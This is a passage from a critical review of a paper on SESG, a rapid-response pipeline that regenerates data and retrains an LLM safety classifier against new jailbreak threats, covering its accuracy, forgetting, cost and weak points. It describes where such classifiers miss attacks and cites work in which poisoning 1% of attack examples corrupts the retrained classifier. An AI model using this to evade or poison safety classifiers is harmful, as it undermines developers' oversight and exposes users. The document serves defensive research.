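| Whole batch | 96.9 | 2.0 | 97.6 | 1.4 |
| Hard samples only | 89.9 | 8.8 | 89.4 | 3.1 |
| Reversed rates | 96.6 | 8.0 | 95.3 | 1.4 |
| SESG's rates | 98.9 | 1.5 | 97.7 | 1.7 |

Reversing the rates adds more samples with the label that most of the hard samples already have. In the gambling round, that label is "harmful", and false alarms increased from 1.5% to 8.0%. In the role-play round, it is "harmless", and the share of missed attacks increased from 2.3% to 4.7%. Both changes are in the direction expected if the balance of labels matters.

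Training on hard samples alone did even worse, though the paper overstates the drop in F1 on role-play. It reports an F1 of 89.4%, the same figure it gives for the detection rate. Calculating F1 from the detection and false-positive rates gives about 93.6%, so the drop is about 5 points rather than 9.

Training on the whole batch worked about as well as training on SESG's selection. On gambling, SESG's version made 10 mistakes on 756 test messages, compared with 19 for the whole batch, and on role-play the two had almost the same F1. The rule's main benefit is therefore less training data, but the reduction may be small. If each version also trains on the original 200,000 records, as its steady general performance suggests, leaving out 1,260 gambling samples cuts the training data by less than 1%. The researchers also didn't test a random selection of the same size, so it's unclear how much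 separating hard samples from easy ones helps.

### Keeping earlier abilities

Yang and colleagues measured forgetting on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts after updating their classifier on a new attack. F1 was about 85% when they trained only the added LoRA parameters and 80% when they trained the whole model. They also updated one classifier on ten attacks in sequence. It caught every test example of the attack it had just learned, but they didn't test whether it still recognised the earlier ones.

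Each SESG update takes longer because SESG retrains from the base model on all the accumulated data. This seems to prevent forgetting. After six rounds, F1 on each earlier threat was at most 0.6 points below its level right after that threat's own round. Developers can undo a bad update by returning to the previous version and leaving the new samples out of later training.

General performance held steady too. The average F1 on six public benchmarks was 85.3% for the first version and 86.8% for the last. The largest gain was 3 points, on both XSTest and a Chinese benchmark. F1 on OpenAI's moderation data fell from 77.0% to 73.8% after the gambling round, then recovered to 76.8%. The paper doesn't report the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic from Sangfor's customers, which would matter more to them than these averages.

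Ming and colleagues repeated all six rounds with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Every final F1 on the six threats was above 95%, so the results don't depend on one model or one lucky training run.

### Time and human work

A typical SESG update takes about 16 hours:

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and prepare the examples | 2 |
| Generating samples | 5 |
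| Checking and rebalancing | 3 |
| Training | 6 |

Reinforcement learning adds about 8 hours, for a total of 24. Sangfor's earlier process, in which staff labelled data by hand and retrained the classifier several times, took 40 to 90 hours. Both ranges are elapsed time, so the fair comparison is with 16 to 24 hours, not with the 2 hours of human work. The paper doesn't report how many of the 40 to 90 hours were human work.

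Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats required updates, and SESG completed 14 of those updates without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the generating models handled poorly. Under the earlier process, staff could deal with at most three or four threats a month.

These production figures are self-reported. Two of the paper's authors work at Sangfor, and Ming did the work there as an intern. The paper gives detailed results for only six of the 15 threats. The researchers released the nine test sets, so others can at least test their own classifiers on the same messages.

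### Slow or mistaken confirmation

The 16 hours begin when staff start to confirm a threat. They exclude the time needed to notice the threat and collect 30 examples, and Sangfor's review before release. The old classifier stays in use until the update is released. If it misses 57% of gambling requests, a service that receives 100 a day lets through about 400 in each week of delay.

A delay matters more when attacks change quickly. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and tested it on the following nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, or about 0.6 percentage points a month. When attacks change this gradually, a few extra days of delay would add few misses.

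When attacks change gradually, updating a detector may not require human confirmation. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on labels it had assigned itself. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same as a detector retrained on human labels. Without retraining, it caught 95.8%. But a detector that labels a wholly new attack "harmless" will train on that mistake, so this method fails on the attacks for which human confirmation is most useful. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

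Peng and colleagues warn against relying only on rapid response when a single answer can cause serious harm, because the damage may occur before the developers have seen an example of the attack. Rapid response suits misuse that requires many exchanges, or in which each failure does little harm.

A mistaken confirmation could be harder to notice than a slow one. Suppose staff decide that ordinary questions about betting odds are harmful. The generator writes similar questions labelled as harmful, and the checker approves them because its instructions come from the same description. If the staff label the test set by the same rule, the new classifier scores well and SESG releases it. The mislabelled samples then stay in the training data for later rounds. Customer complaints about false alarms might be the first sign of the error.

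The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real threat as harmless traffic, so no update begins and the classifier keeps missing it.

Attackers could also try to corrupt the examples. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that altering 1% of the attack examples given to a rapid-response system could make the retrained classifier reject nearly all harmless questions in a chosen format. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation partly to prevent such manipulation. They haven't tested how reliably staff would detect it, and the 2 hours allotted to each threat leave limited time to check for it.
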